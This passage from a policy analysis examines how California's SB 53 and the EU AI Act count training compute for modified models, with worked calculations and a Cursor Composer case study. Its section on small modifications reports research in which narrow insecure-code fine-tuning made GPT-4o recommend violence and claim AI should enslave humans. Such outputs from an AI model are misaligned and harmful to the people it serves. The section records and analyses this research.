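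A court could also consider why the Commission declined to make every modifier a provider. The Commission thought this unnecessary for minor changes, even though recital 109 would have limited most modifiers' duties to their own work. SB 53 has no similar limit, so under the whole-history reading, a company that made a minor change would have the same basic duties as any other frontier developer. This is a reason to doubt that California's Legislature would have intended that result without saying so.

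Case 2 is the other side's best argument from European law. In its draft, the AI Office recognized that a model could cross a threshold during modification without anyone having had to assess its risks, and it proposed making the modifier responsible. The final guidelines still make the modifier responsible when its share is large enough, as it is in case 2. Under the split reading, that model would have no responsible developer in California, and a court that accepted this reading would have to leave it to the Legislature to close the gap.

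## How the compute of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is measured

To apply the tests in California and Europe, someone has to work out how much compute A and B used, either from the model's design or from records of the chips. The two methods give similar answers for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is harder to count because a developer uses a lot of compute to produce and score attempts before changing any parameters, and people can disagree about how much of that compute counts as training.

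### The two methods

The architecture method starts from the model's design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Engineers call this a forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, which takes about four more operations per parameter: two to carry the error back through the model and two to work out how each parameter should change. The two passes together take six operations, so a model with P parameters and D training tokens needs roughly

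C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission applies this formula in the annex to its guidelines. In one example, it calculates that training an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, P should include only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 200 billion of them for each token takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 200 billion.

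The formula ignores the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the fuller calculation. Most of that training used texts of about 8,000 tokens. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

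The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

The formula multiplies the number of chips (N), the time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in operations per second (H), and the utilisation (U), which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used A100 chips for a total of 200,000 hours. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, the chips performed about 10^23 operations. A modifier can find the number of chips and hours on its cloud bill, but it has to measure or guess the utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20 and 60 percent for most language model training.

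In a comparison of 23 models, the same study found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both results and take an average, using the geometric mean according to the main text but the harmonic mean according to the annex. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study and stated that the wider project informed the Commission's guidelines. However, the Commission didn't adopt the double calculation and lets providers choose which method to use.

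### Fine-tuning all the weights or only a few

The formula for ordinary fine-tuning is the same, except that D is the number of tokens in the new data multiplied by the number of times the model goes through it. Developers often repeat fine-tuning data, and each repetition uses as much compute as the first.

Many modifiers save money by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. It would be natural to assume that training 1 percent as many weights takes 1 percent of the compute, but it takes about two-thirds. Each token still has to pass through the whole model, and the error still has to travel back through it to reach the added weights, which usually sit throughout the model. The modifier avoids only the last step, working out how the frozen parameters should change, which accounts for two of the six operations. With P frozen parameters and S added ones, the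 sum is

C ≈ (4P + 6S) × D

If S is 1 percent of P, this comes to 4.06 × P × D, or 68 percent of the compute for full fine-tuning. The larger saving is in memory, which neither California nor the EU counts.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts, score them and update the parameters. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Updating the model on that token takes the usual six operations per parameter. Some developers also run a frozen copy of the model over every attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one, which adds another two.

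In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count all of this as 10 × P × T, where T is the number of tokens in all the problems and attempts. Without the frozen copy, the multiplier is 8. They trained models on chess puzzles and scored the moves with a simple rule, so scoring took almost no compute. If another language model scores the attempts, it adds about two operations per parameter of that model for each token it processes, and more if it also generates written reasoning.

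Developers may also generate attempts that they never train on. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends filtering out problems on which every attempt received the same score, because the model can't learn anything from them. If a developer discards half its attempts, generation takes four operations per parameter for each token it trains on, instead of two.

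Generating the training data can take a much larger share of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each practice move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training on that move took 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

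The hardware method counts all of this work if the developer runs it on its own chips. However, it would overstate the number of operations in reinforcement learning if the developer multiplied all its chip time by a typical training utilisation. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation is usually much lower than in ordinary training. Khatri and colleagues used separate groups of chips for generating text and updating the model, which makes each easier to measure.

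### A worked example

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 200 billion active parameters, and its developers train it in three stages:

- The base run uses 70 trillion tokens.
- Fine-tuning goes through 10 billion tokens three times and updates all the parameters.
- Reinforcement learning uses 500 million attempts averaging 20,000 tokens each, including the problem, for a total of 10^13 tokens. A judge with the same number of active parameters reads every attempt once. The developer trains on every attempt and doesn't use a frozen copy of the model.

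| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Share of full total | Share if only updates count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^13) | 8.4 × 10^25 | 80.8% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^10) | 3.6 × 10^22 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.8% | Left out |
| Reinforcement learning: judging | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.8% | Left out |
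| Reinforcement learning: updating | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^26 | 100% | 9.6 × 10^25 in all |

Leaving out generation and judging cuts the reinforcement learning figure by 40 percent, from 2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25. The total falls by about 8 percent, but that takes the model from above California's threshold to below it. If the developer counts generation and leaves out only the judge, the total is 1.0004 × 10^26, which is too close to the threshold for any estimate to establish whether the model is above it.

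If company A did the base run and company B did the rest, B's own compute is at most about 2 × 10^25 operations, so B is not a frontier developer on the own-compute or split reading. On the split reading, whether B's version is a frontier model still depends on what is counted. On the whole-history reading, whether B is a frontier developer also depends on what is counted. In Europe, B's addition is either 24 or 14 percent of A's compute, both below one third.

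The choice of training method hardly affects the total in fine-tuning, because that stage uses so little compute. It has a larger effect in reinforcement learning. If B trained only added weights equal to 1 percent of the model, reinforcement learning would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 2 × 10^25.

The hardware method gives the same answer for the base run if A used 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 97 days at 40 percent utilisation. (An H100's peak speed is close to 10^15 operations per second in a common number format.) An outsider who guessed 50 percent utilisation would get 1.05 × 10^26 for the base run alone. For anyone without A's records, guessing the utilisation is a bigger source of error than how generation and judging are counted.

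### What the European annex includes and excludes

The Commission's annex defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. A provider assessing whether its model has systemic risk must count compute cumulatively and should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its rule on synthetic data (training data that a model produces) fits the generation step well. Under the cumulative definition, a provider must count the compute it used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data it rejected. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores attempts, but not the compute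 used to run one. The general rule probably covers running it, because the scores help to improve the model. The total in the worked example would therefore probably be 1.04 × 10^26 under the annex.

Providers may leave out the following:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests that don't improve the model, such as safety evaluations
- research and failed experiments that helped only because people learned from them
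- training the teacher model used in distillation
- repeating calculations to save memory

The provider must give an estimate that is, in its best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent, and must document its assumptions. It must count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

An error of 30 percent is tolerable under the European threshold, which creates a presumption that a provider can contest. It would cause more difficulty under California's fixed threshold. With that error, an estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 could mean a true figure anywhere from 7.3 × 10^25 to 1.35 × 10^26, and an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 could mean one as high as 1.25 × 10^26. In both versions of the worked example, the true figure could therefore be on either side of California's threshold.

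Erben and colleagues also suggest that, unless the regulator asks, developers need not track techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20 percent of training compute. This simplification works badly in the example, where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up 19.3 percent of the total, so the developer could apparently leave out both and report 8.4 × 10^25. They argue that this tolerance is acceptable because compute thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. That is reasonable for choosing which models deserve attention, but a company close to 10^26 needs a definite answer about its legal duties.

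### Counting everything upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* because they expect developers to exploit whatever a narrow one omits. Under their seven principles, regulators would count all the compute and money a developer spends upstream of the final system, except what went into open resources the developer obtained for free or into work done only to reduce risks to society. Regulators would also accept reasonable estimates, require an itemized report that auditors can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

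| Compute used for | Commission's annex (cumulative count) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | Included | Included |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Included, unless the teacher was free and open |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Excluded if they produced only lessons | Included |
| Training only to reduce risks | Included | Excluded if capabilities don't improve |
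| Training a free, open model that the developer starts from | Included | Excluded |

Whether the teacher's training compute is counted makes the largest difference. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, using 10^24 operations, and the developer uses another 3 × 10^23 operations to train a student with 50 billion parameters on that data. The student's total is 1.3 × 10^24 operations under the annex and about 3 × 10^26 under Casper and colleagues' first principle.

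They call the narrower approach a loophole and give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. The model's widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They also credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final annex excludes these models.

The Commission's exclusion is easier to apply because a company that buys another company's outputs usually can't find out how much compute was used to train the teacher model. One teacher may also contribute to hundreds of students, and counting its full training compute for each would give some very small models enormous totals. But a developer that trains a teacher mainly to produce one student has a weak case for excluding the teacher's compute.

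Erben and colleagues would exclude even the compute used to generate synthetic data if other developers could reuse the data, so the student model's total would be only 3 × 10^23. They don't want to treat a company that generates its own data worse than one that buys the same data. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, which left the Commission little room to adopt their approach. They would count the compute used to run a teacher model when its output depends on the student's current state, because nobody could easily reuse that output elsewhere.

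They also disagree with Casper and colleagues about safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues would address this by requiring developers to justify each exemption in the itemized report. In the worked example, however, classifying even a fifth of the reinforcement learning as safety work could bring the model's total down close to the threshold, so an auditor would have to examine the justification closely.

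A smaller dispute is whether to count compute from failed runs. If a run crashes and the developer resumes it from a saved copy, the work up to that copy is still part of the model and should count under any approach. Compute used after the last saved copy, or on a version that the developer abandoned, does not affect the final parameters. Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned versions because they consider them research. Casper and colleagues include them because a developer could otherwise avoid counting compute-heavy parts of a project by labeling them experiments.

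The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for free, open resources matters most to modifiers. If B downloads A's open-weight model, B would exclude A's compute, as it would under the own-compute reading of SB 53. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, so that it can't restart its count from zero by publishing a half-trained model. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. But they don't recommend a rule for modifying an open model that is already above the threshold. They weren't interpreting any particular law, and SB 53 has no exemption for open models, so their principle is a proposal for legislators.

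### Several models from one base

Developers often build several models from one base, and each model's total includes all the compute used to train the base. Suppose a developer trains a base with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24 to make a chat model and, separately, 1.5 × 10^25 to make a coding model. The chat model totals 9.5 × 10^25 and the coding model 1.05 × 10^26, so only the coding model is above California's threshold. The compute used to turn the base into one model shouldn't count toward the other, because neither model contains the other's changes.

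If A later merges the two models, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add both later stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Adding the two models' totals would count the base twice and give 2 × 10^26.

When a developer joins finished models as the experts in a larger model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model's compute. They argue that combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones, but admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission's annex instead includes the compute used to train all the combined weights. If ten models each took 10^25 operations, the total would be 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' recommendation and 10^26 under the annex.

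### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning

Before reasoning models became common, how later training was counted rarely affected the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1 percent of its pre-training, though they had to guess how many examples Meta used at each step. They also examined Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI trained to prefer better answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training.

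DeepSeek has disclosed more than most developers of reasoning models, but estimates of its models' post-training compute still differ widely. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues, citing an outside estimate, put post-training at about 20 percent of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, or 25 percent of pre-training. The figures differ partly because the first covers only reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight to that stage from pre-training, while the second covers all of R1's post-training. The lower figure also appears to be a ratio of chip time, which is an unreliable measure of the number of operations chips perform when they are generating text.

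The compute used for reinforcement learning has since grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues, citing the companies, report that OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Reinforcement learning's share of total compute can't be calculated from these figures. If a developer started with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute, which was 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute, and used ten times as much without changing the pre-training, reinforcement learning would make up 27 percent of the total.

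Small-scale experiments suggest that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may keep rising. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with different mixtures of pre-training and reinforcement learning to find the best split of each compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. These budgets were around a million times smaller than 10^26, and chess is much narrower than the work of a general-purpose model. The best split also depended on the test, and more pre-training was often better when a model could make sixteen attempts at each puzzle.

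Khatri and colleagues ran larger experiments, including one run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, but these were still far smaller than frontier training. They could predict the later results of that run from its first half. They also found that performance levels off at a point that depends on the training method. If these findings hold for larger models, a developer should be able to plan its reinforcement learning in advance, which would make it easier to apply SB 53's test of the compute that a person "intends to use".

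Leading developers rarely publish how they divide compute between stages, so the share in the largest models of 2026 is uncertain, though these figures make a fifth or more plausible. At that level, how a law counts the compute used to generate and judge attempts could determine whether it covers models within about 10 percent of the threshold. It could affect more models if developers discard many of the attempts.

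### The choices SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 names the stages of training to count but gives no method for counting them. A developer therefore has to decide:

- **Which method to use and how much error to accept.** The statute doesn't choose between the architecture and hardware methods or allow a margin like the Commission's 30 percent.
- **Whether to include generating and judging.** The wording favors including them. Paragraph (i)(2) counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which can't happen without attempts and scores.
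- **Whether to include synthetic data.** Computing "for the original training run" could include preparing data for it or only the run itself.
- **Whether to include a teacher's training.** The phrase "a preceding foundation model" makes this hard to argue.
- **Whether to include abandoned runs.** "The original training run", in the singular, suggests that only the run that produced the model counts.
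- **How to count merged models.** The statute doesn't specify whether a shared base counts once or whether a model can have more than one original run.
- **What to do when the original developer's figure is secret.** California has no equivalent of the fixed amounts that the Commission provides for modifiers in this position.

Developers might use the guidance on counting compute that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, that guidance lets a developer leave out the compute used to train a teacher model and discarded versions of a model. It has no legal force in California, but a company that followed it could show that it hadn't invented a method to stay below the threshold. Because SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their totals, outsiders may never learn which method a company used.

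## Whether compute shows how much a modification changes a model

SB 53's running total and the Commission's one-third rule both use compute as a substitute for examining the model. Scaling laws partly support this when a developer trains a model from scratch. They don't show that a modification using more compute changes a model more, and experiments on modified models suggest that compute and the amount of change are only weakly related.

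### Comparing a model before and after

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers how a regulator could measure such a change. The study includes no tests of models and sets no numerical threshold, so it offers a method but no evidence about whether the one-third rule works.

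Their first approach is to test both versions of the model. A regulator could score each on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences:

d = |O₁ − M₁| + |O₂ − M₂| + |O₃ − M₃| + |O₄ − M₄|

Here O is the original model's score on an ability and M is the modified model's. If the original model scores 3, 3, 2 and 4 on four abilities and the modified model scores 3, 4, 2 and 3, the distance is 2.

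Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. This would help with chains of modifications, which the one-third rule handles poorly. If company C undoes company B's changes to company A's model, the distance from the original model's behavior falls back to zero, even though the compute total keeps rising.

A regulator could instead compare the two versions' answers to individual questions. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so the study recommends a measure called CAPA, which corrects for this:

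CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent of the questions. If the two versions agree on 90 percent, CAPA is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that they are no more alike than unrelated models. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

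Comparing a model's answers before and after a modification can give a different result from comparing its ability scores. The modified model might get different questions right but do equally well at each level of difficulty, which would leave its ability scores unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor comparing ability scores because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do.

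Their second approach replaces most of the testing with a proxy, such as the modification's cost, its compute, or the amount and variety of its data. They argue that researchers must first check that the proxy works. Researchers would take one type of modification at a time, vary its amount across several models, and measure how much the ability scores changed. A regulator would set a threshold only if the proxy predicted those changes well.

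The study gives several reasons to expect that compute is only loosely related to how much a modification changes a model. Some fine-tuning methods change a model more than others do with the same compute. Removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Quantization can change how a model behaves, but the study doesn't treat compute as a meaningful measure of this kind of modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model.

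### Small modifications with wide effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known example of a small modification with a wide effect. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were "misaligned", for example recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

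This training used very little compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but if the model has 200 billion parameters and the examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them took roughly 4 × 10^18 operations. B's addition in case 1 was about 2,500 times larger, though it was still tiny compared with A's training run.

As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some copies of GPT-4o on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither set developed similar misalignment. The amount of training was about the same in each case, so the difference came from the data rather than the compute. Light training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

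The 20 percent figure probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a broader test of 240 sentences for the model to complete, then ran the same test on 12 open-weight models.

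Each model received the same 5,400 examples in 43 training steps, once with insecure code and once with secure code. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a second random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 models became reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three became more misaligned with one seed but not the other. The remaining seven showed no effect according to the study's table, although its text gives the number as six.

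Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three inconsistent models, gave different results with two seeds, even though the data and compute were the same. The gap between its insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points with the other, which was. The amount of training can therefore reveal little about how much it changes a model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes a similar point about fine-tuned models in general, that testing one version doesn't establish how the next version from the same recipe will behave.

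A model's behavior doesn't change steadily within a single run either. By step 8 of 40 in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task and showed almost no misalignment. Misalignment then increased sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful, because a smaller Qwen model in their experiments was still improving at the coding task when misalignment appeared. The two groups used different models and runs of different lengths, which may explain the disagreement. Nobody could have worked out the change in behavior from the number of steps in either case.

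### Fine-tuning that changes little

Much fine-tuning has no such effect, including that of the seven unaffected models and the secure-code controls. Betley and colleagues also found almost no misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4o on number sequences that an ordinary copy of GPT-4o had written. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models in which the misalignment rate stayed well below 1 percent after training on insecure code.

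These results show only that a model didn't become misaligned, and it may have changed in other ways. The secure-code models presumably wrote different code after fine-tuning, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw a slight decline in alignment even in some of them. Still, a rule that treated every fine-tuned model as a new one would cover many models whose general behavior had hardly changed.

### Reinforcement learning and capability

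The insecure-code experiments concern how a model tends to behave. DeepSeek's R1-Zero better illustrates a modification that increased what a model could do. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 base model, with no worked examples to imitate. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts raised it to 86.7 percent without further training. By Khatri and colleagues' figures, the reinforcement learning took about 4 percent as much chip time as V3's pre-training.

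DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base, using some fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, the training took about 46,000 chip-hours, less than half as many as R1-Zero. R1 scored 79.8 percent. The comparison makes R1 look more efficient than it was, because its developers could build on what they had learned from R1-Zero. Still, the modification that used less compute produced a better result on the same test.

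How much the reinforcement learning changed the model depends partly on the test. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first try. But except in the smallest models, the share solved within sixteen tries barely changed and sometimes fell. The training seems to have made those models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, without enabling them to solve many new ones. That is still a large improvement for someone who relies on the first answer. These results may not hold for large general-purpose models.

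The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that fine-tuning works exponentially faster when the base model is already more skilled at the task. If real models behave similarly, B would achieve a larger improvement with the same compute by starting from a better model, and that improvement would be partly due to A's training.

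### Other ways to decide which modifiers to regulate

Legislators could use something other than compute to decide which modifiers to regulate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares more than a dozen possible triggers. It suggests that a good trigger should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and avoid covering too many people. The table gives the paper's assessment of the main candidates.

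| Trigger | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the modification | Fairly easy to measure; tends to pick out companies with the most resources | Misses cheap changes that increase risk; a modifier can stop just below the line |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Fairly easy to measure; more precise than the type of change | Misses small but risky datasets and changes made without fine-tuning |
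| Type of data, such as material on biological weapons | Targets particular risks | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
| Type of change, such as altering safety features | Fairly easy to identify; sometimes a good guide to risk | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques can make the list out of date |
| Size of the company | Easy to measure; targets those most able to comply | A poor guide to risk |
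| Improvement in capability | Probably a good guide to some risks | Requires testing, which is possible only after the modification |

None of these triggers meets all four criteria. The ones that are easiest to measure are the weakest indicators of risk. The capability trigger comes closest to measuring risk, but a company can't tell whether it has met that trigger until it has finished training. Williams and colleagues also rate compute a little too favorably. They describe it as fairly easy to measure, but concede elsewhere that modifiers may not always be able to work out how much they have used.

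Company size works better in SB 53 than its low rating suggests, because the statute uses revenue only to decide how heavy a frontier developer's duties are. Several researchers would combine compute with other triggers. Williams and colleagues would treat heavy compute use as one warning sign among several. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg would pair a compute threshold with a check on whether the change created or increased risks.

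### A fixed total, a fraction and a capability test

A fixed total like California's describes the scale of a model's training, and the experiments give no reason to doubt that scale matters. Among the open-weight models, the reliable cases of misalignment were in the largest ones. If anything, this supports counting A's compute when classifying B's version, as the split and whole-history readings do. But a total is a bad measure of how much B changed the model. Adding 4 percent more compute would take a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations above California's threshold and leave one trained with 9 × 10^25 below it, even if both improved by the same amount.

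The own-compute and split readings make B's duties depend on how much compute B used. This is a real weakness of both readings, because the experiments show that B can change a model a great deal with very little compute. The whole-history reading would cover B in case 1, but only because A's model was already above the threshold, so it would treat harmless fine-tuning the same way as dangerous fine-tuning.

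A fraction of the original compute is at least meant to measure the modification itself. But R1-Zero's 4 percent is far below one third, so the Commission would have to use its general test of significant change to cover a modification like that. Lowering the fraction to 3 percent would cover R1-Zero but still miss the insecure-code training by a very wide margin. Of these experiments, only the chess study included modifications larger than a third of the original compute, and its models were very small. The Commission expects nearly every change of that size to be significant, and it may well be right.

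A capability test would have detected the change in R1-Zero, but it might have missed the change in the misaligned GPT-4o, whose abilities may have changed much less than its behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this weakness and suggest adding a profile of a model's tendencies, which they leave for future work. Tendencies are hard to score consistently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They warn that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off that researchers choose. Computing time is a smaller obstacle in some cases, since *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of fine-tuning recipes like its own takes only minutes to hours.

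This evidence can't settle whose compute SB 53 counts. The Legislature chose to count operations whether or not they achieve anything, and no experiment can establish what it meant by compute that a person "has used". At most, the results support an argument that one reading would serve the law's purposes better than another.

They are more relevant to SB 53's requirement of a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version", which depends partly on facts about the model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8 percent afterwards, and lists this as relevant evidence for reporting under SB 53. If the developer's old report presented the model as safe for medical questions, it would struggle to call that drop insubstantial, however little compute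 the fine-tuning took.

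## Two modified models tested against the rules

Few companies that modify someone else's model publish how much compute they used, but two disclosed enough in 2026 to test the Californian and European rules. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, reported what share of the compute behind its Composer models was its own. The information company Thomson Reuters published operation counts for its Thomson models.

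### What Cursor disclosed

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users found out, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson confirmed it and said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described Cursor's work as continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning under an authorized commercial partnership.

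The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on data consisting mostly of code, then on longer texts, and then briefly on selected coding tasks. After that, Cursor used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own editor, updating all the model's parameters. Nearly all of this training is either named in SB 53 or easily qualifies as an "other" material modification. The report doesn't give the total number of computing operations.

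Cursor built Composer 2.5, released on 18 May, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor says its additional training and reinforcement learning account for 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute. Build Fast with AI and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* both describe a launch chart that attributes 7.5 percent to Kimi K2.5 and 7.5 percent to its predecessor, Kimi K2.

### Estimating the operations

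Cursor's percentages give a total once one of the parts is known in operations. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). The architecture formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

If that is 7.5 percent of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, of which about 3.4 × 10^25 were Cursor's and 6 × 10^24 were Moonshot's. If the base model accounted for one quarter of Composer 2's total, that total was about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, of which 1.8 × 10^25 were Cursor's.

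The equal shares for the two Kimi models offer a partial check. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose text also covers later models, gives about 15 trillion tokens of pre-training for Kimi K2.5. At the same model size, that is 2.9 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as for K2. Cursor's figure is also physically plausible. Ten thousand Nvidia B200 chips could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in about six weeks at 40 percent utilisation. Cursor had raised $2.3 billion the year before.

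The estimate is still rough, mainly because Cursor did not explain what it meant by "compute". If it compared chip-hours, the shares could be too high or too low. Cursor trained on recent Nvidia chips using low-precision number formats, a combination that performs more operations per hour than older equipment, but reinforcement learning leaves more of the chips' capacity unused.

Cursor may also have left some computing out of its figure. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the chips that generated the attempts for Composer 2's reinforcement learning. If Cursor used the same arrangement for Composer 2.5 and counted only the computing for updating the model, including the computing for generating attempts would raise its figure by up to a third, assuming it trained on every attempt. The total would then be about 5 × 10^25. It would reach 10^26 only if the Kimi models' share were about 6 percent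 instead of 15.

### Composer in California and Europe

On these figures, neither Composer model is a frontier model in California under any of the three readings. Even the whole-history reading, which adds Moonshot's operations to Cursor's, puts Composer 2.5 at less than half the threshold. Cursor does not appear to have published a transparency report under SB 53 for either model. This is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, since Cursor might also believe the law doesn't cover coding models.

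Cursor added more than five times the original compute for Composer 2.5 and about three times for Composer 2, both far more than Europe's one-third rule requires. It would fall below the threshold only if its true share of the total compute were 25 percent or lower, which is hard to reconcile with the figures it published.

The totals also pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations. If Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor would have to notify the European Commission and assess the model's systemic risks. Moonshot's 6 × 10^24 operations had left Kimi K2.5 below that threshold.

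The test that the Commission dropped from its April 2025 draft was meant for this situation, but the one-third rule covers Composer anyway because Cursor added so much compute. Whose compute counts does not affect the outcome, and California and Europe give different results mainly because California's threshold is ten times Europe's.

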